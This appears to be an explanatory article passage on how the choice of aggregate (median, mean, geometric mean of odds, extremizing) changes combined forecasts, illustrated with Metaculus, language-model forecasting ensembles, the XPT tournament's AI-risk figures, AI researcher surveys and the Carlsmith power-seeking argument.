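On Metaculus, 36% of the 899 questions had resolved yes. When Sevilla extremized relative to 36% instead of 50%, using the factor from theory, the Brier score improved from 0.111 to 0.106 and the log score from 0.351 to 0.340. Switching from the median to the geometric mean of odds had improved the scores by the same amount. Sevilla knew the 36% only because the questions had already resolved, though the share had been fairly stable over time.

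For rare events, the choice of reference point can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the aggregate. The five forecasters who said 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% have a geometric mean of odds of 1.0%. Extremizing it away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 changes the log-odds from −4.58 to −6.87, which lowers the aggregate to 0.1%. Extremizing it away from 0.01% by the same factor raises the aggregate to 9.4%. Past frequencies can be used to choose the reference point for rain and Metaculus questions, but no such record exists for an event such as human extinction.

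### Groups of language models

In tests on language models, neither the median nor the mean has been consistently more accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents independently search the news and forecast the same question. The mean and median of their forecasts had practically the same Brier score (0.1140 and 0.1138). Having another model read all the forecasts and choose a number was less accurate than simple averaging, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that looked for disagreements and ran further searches to resolve them did better. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a version of this supervisor on a different system and found it less accurate than the mean. Averaging several runs of the same agent improved accuracy in that system, and averaging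 their log-odds improved it slightly more.

The median was clearly less accurate than the mean in Douven's test of 15 language models, which had to answer without searching. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than either. But always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, and the mean was no better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the statements that turned out to be true. The mean therefore probably beat the median more by staying closer to 50%, which is best for a group that knows very little, than through skill. Extremizing these forecasts would have made them worse.

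Douven also trained a logistic regression on earlier questions to set the weight of each language model's forecast. It scored 0.241, slightly better than answering 50% every time. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

Peng and colleagues found a larger benefit from learned weights. They combined 1,121 pairs of language models and checked how often a pair matched or beat the best single model in its comparison group, which was always excluded from the pair. With equal weights, 6.2% of pairs did so using the mean and 4.6% using the geometric mean of odds. With learned weights on the probabilities, 28.1% did. The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so these results can't show which of those two is more accurate, but they support Simon M's finding that the choice of weights matters more than the choice of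 average.

Whether extremizing improves language models' forecasts depends on the system. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, sometimes 60% when 85% would have been right, and that simple extremizing often brought large gains. This corrects a bias in each model's forecasts, so it can help even when all the models have the same information. Murphy tested a similar correction on an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall improvement.

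### The tournament's resolved questions

The XPT also asked about nearer events, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 questions whose answers were known by then. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for using the group's median instead of relying on one member, but it doesn't show that the median is more accurate than other aggregates.

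The group did much worse on the four questions about progress on AI benchmarks, including when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but most of these forecasts were too low. The median can't correct that, because the middle forecast is also too low. The mean does somewhat better if a few people expected the progress, but it can't exceed the highest forecast. Extremizing away from 50% would have increased the error, since multiplying the log odds by 1.5 turns 9.7% into 3.4%.

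## How the choice changes published figures for AI risk

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. (Hadshar reverses the two totals, but her table of AI forecasts lists 88 superforecasters.) In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their numbers in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts.

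Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward an accurate forecast. For dates after 2030 the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. These are the group medians for AI that Hadshar reports:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
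| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament counted the second event as extinction. The superforecasters' figures for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. They answered that question separately, and the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for the total, so the difference of about half a percentage point does not measure the risk from other causes.

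Readers can't always tell that these numbers are medians. In the interview, Karger describes the experts' 6% forecast for extinction from any cause as "averaged across all of the experts", although it is the median.

### The same forecasts under three rules

Vasco Grilo reanalyzed 163 forecasts from the tournament of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. He converted each to a constant yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, left out seven forecasts of exactly zero, and combined the rest. The yearly rates below are his, and the last column gives the equivalent risk over the whole period.

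| | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.120% | between 3.5% and 8.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | about 0.4% |

The median yearly rate converts directly to a probability for 2100 because the same forecasters are in the middle on either scale, so the median for 2100 is 1 − (1 − 0.000129)^78, or 1.0%. The same calculation with the mean gives 8.9%, which is too high, as it was in the earlier ten-year example. A low forecast for 2100 is about 78 times its yearly rate, but the highest forecast in the data, about 92%, is only 29 times its yearly rate of 3.19%. The other multiples fall between these, so the mean for 2100 must be at least 29 times 0.120%, or 3.5%. The geometric mean of odds is easier to convert, since most of the forecasts are low enough that multiplying by 78 is nearly right.

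The mean of Grilo's yearly rates is 22 times the geometric mean of odds. For risk by 2100, the ratio is between 8 and 21, so part of the difference may come from using yearly rates, which widens the gap between the highest forecasts and the rest. Someone quoting the tournament could still put the risk at 0.4%, 1% or several percent.

The individual forecasts differed much more than the results of the three rules. Excluding zeros, forecasts of the risk by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to about 37% at the 95th. Grilo concluded that whether you side with the optimists or the pessimists matters far more than which of the usual aggregates you pick.

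The pooled median of 1% also depends on whom the organizers recruited. More than half of the forecasters were superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%. The pooled median would probably have been higher with more AI experts.

### What to do with the zeros

Six of the seven zeros came from superforecasters. Grilo considered a forecast of exactly zero unreasonable, but supposed that the forecasters who gave it meant an astronomically low risk. If so, leaving out the zeros tilts the sample toward higher forecasts, because it removes seven of the lowest and keeps all the highest.

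Putting the zeros back lowers the mean only from 0.120% to 0.115%. It shifts the median down by three and a half places in the order. The geometric mean of odds depends entirely on how the analyst treats them:

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Geometric mean of odds, yearly |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.0055% |
| Replace them with the 5th percentile of the other forecasts | 0.0038% |
| Replace them with the lowest of the other forecasts | 0.0023% |
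| Keep them | 0 |

The second row follows the default in *R/agg.R*, a file for combining forecasts in the public software package aggutils. The third row is closer to Grilo's guess about what the forecasters meant, and it is less than half the figure he published.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and far more respondents than the XPT. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the mean has a standard error of only about 0.6 points. The 11-point gap between the median and the mean therefore reflects real disagreement among the researchers, and surveying more of them wouldn't close it.

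Switching between the median and the mean doesn't fix every problem with a survey. The researchers' survey also included a narrower question, about extinction or a similarly severe loss of power caused by people being unable to control advanced AI. This is one way the broader event could happen, so it can't be more likely than that event. Yet the narrower question had a median answer of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, which were double the median and a fifth above the mean for the broader question. People tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small change in the answers may be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

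### Multiplying medians

In a report on AI systems that seek power, the researcher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the overall risk. The forecasting company Good Judgment had 21 superforecasters review the argument separately in September 2022. It later let them debate the questions with other superforecasters and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

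| Premise | Carlsmith | September 2022 median | May 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant AI systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, for example over $1 trillion | 65% | 30% | 25% |
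| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the figures above** | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Median of the forecasters' overall answers** | | 0.3% | 1% |

In September 2022 the product of the medians was about three times the median overall answer, but by May 2023 it was a fifth of the median overall answer. The person in the middle on one premise is usually not in the middle on the next, so the product of the medians may not match anyone's view. A rule of thumb can't correct for this because the product can be either too high or too low.

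Eighteen of the 21 reviewers gave a usable number for the overall risk in September 2022. Their median was 0.25% before rounding, and their mean was 2.6%. One of them entered 0.0%, which makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Without that entry, it is 0.17%.

Most of the mean came from five reviewers who answered between 5% and 15%. Two of them gave totals far above the product of their probabilities for the six premises. One answered 15% with a product of 0.4%, and the other answered 5% with a product of 0.007%. Replacing these two totals with the products lowers the mean from 2.6% to about 1.5%, but the median only from 0.25% to 0.2%. The median's resistance to odd answers is useful if the two totals were mistakes, but they may not have been. One concern mentioned in the questionnaire was that splitting a risk into many steps leads people to underestimate it, and a reviewer who shared this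 concern had a reason to give a higher total.

### Dates

Forecasts of when something will happen are usually skewed toward late dates, because answers can't be earlier than the present but can be centuries away. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of matching a typical human in most professions, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. A few late answers can cause a gap this large. In a group of 25, changing one answer from 2040 to 3000 raises the mean by 38 years. The mean also can't include anyone who answers "never", while the median can count that answer as later than all the others.

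In the XPT, the AI experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The 2060 date is a median of medians. Each superforecaster gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of such a system, and the institute took the middle one. A forecaster whose own date is before 2060 puts the chance by 2060 at 50% or more, and one whose date is later puts it at 50% or less. So if people answer both questions consistently, the median probability for 2060 is also 50%. With means, the average probability for the average date need not be 50%.

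The wording of the question could still change the number a lot. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The tournament had defined advanced AI by a list of capabilities, while the survey's definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation of the economy.

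Some dates are also conditional. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published newer medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AI will reach that level this century. Forecasters who think it may well take longer have to set that possibility aside, so the medians are probably earlier than they would otherwise be.

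### A dispute about the geometric mean

An essay by a writer using the name Froolow extended the disagreement over the geometric mean of odds to AI risk. Froolow treated the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument as uncertain, used survey answers to simulate many possible values of the overall risk, and summarized them with the geometric mean of odds. That mean is low when many of the simulated risks are tiny.

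One reader objected with an example of three equally likely worlds where the chance of doom is 0%, 50% and 100%. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should put the chance at 50%. The geometric mean of odds is undefined here, and the reader said that a single survey respondent who answered 0% could have reduced the model's estimate to zero. Another reader agreed that the method fails unless extreme values are rare.

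The best defense is that survey answers are people's opinions, not possible worlds. If those people are calibrated, a very low answer reflects strong evidence and should count heavily.

This applies to combining people's forecasts, but a simulation mixes one person's answer to the first premise with other people's answers to the rest, so its results are not the opinions of any forecaster. If each result is an equally likely value of the true risk, the probability of catastrophe is the mean of these results. An analyst could still use the geometric mean of odds to combine opinions on each premise before running the simulation.

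Taking the mean at the end can still produce a low estimate. If a simulation draws the probability of each premise independently, the mean of its results equals the product of the premises' means. For the September 2022 reviews, that product is about 0.8%, less than a third of the 2.6% average of the reviewers' own totals. Part of the difference comes from the two reviewers whose totals were far above the product of their premises. Another part comes from reviewers who gave high answers to several premises, a pattern that independent draws remove.

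### What to check beside a headline median

The answers varied so widely that the choice of aggregate could matter a great deal. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but Molly Hickman, who analyzed the tournament's data, reported that one of them had answered 21.9% in the first stage. In a group of 88, one answer that high makes the mean at least about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the median.

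It also matters who the forecasters were and how the organizers chose them. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Results also differ for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other people's opinions. For these subsets, Hadshar reports median forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, against 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. That would be a reason to prefer the lower figures if this skill carried over to predicting events in 2100, but there is little evidence on whether it does. Accuracy on nearer questions doesn't help us decide whom to believe either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation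 between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

A later project shows why separate medians can be more informative than a pooled one. Rodriguez and Harris discuss a group of 22 people whom the institute brought together because they disagreed about AI. The concerned side put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. If everyone had given their own side's figure, the pooled median would have been the larger side's figure. The two sides were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, at 40% and 30%, so a large part of their disagreement was about timing.

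Even a summary as stable as the median can shift when fewer people answer. Seventy-eight of the 88 superforecasters filled in the survey after the tournament. The median of their tournament forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88, although nobody had changed a forecast. For the AI experts, going from 29 people to 21 lowered the median from 3% to 2%. Some publications help with this problem by giving a confidence interval around the median. The interval covers only the uncertainty about where the middle of such a group lies, so it can be narrow even when every member of the group is very unsure.

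Published figures can also depend on how people entered their answers, including whether they could choose zero or very small numbers. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. A staff member at the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this.
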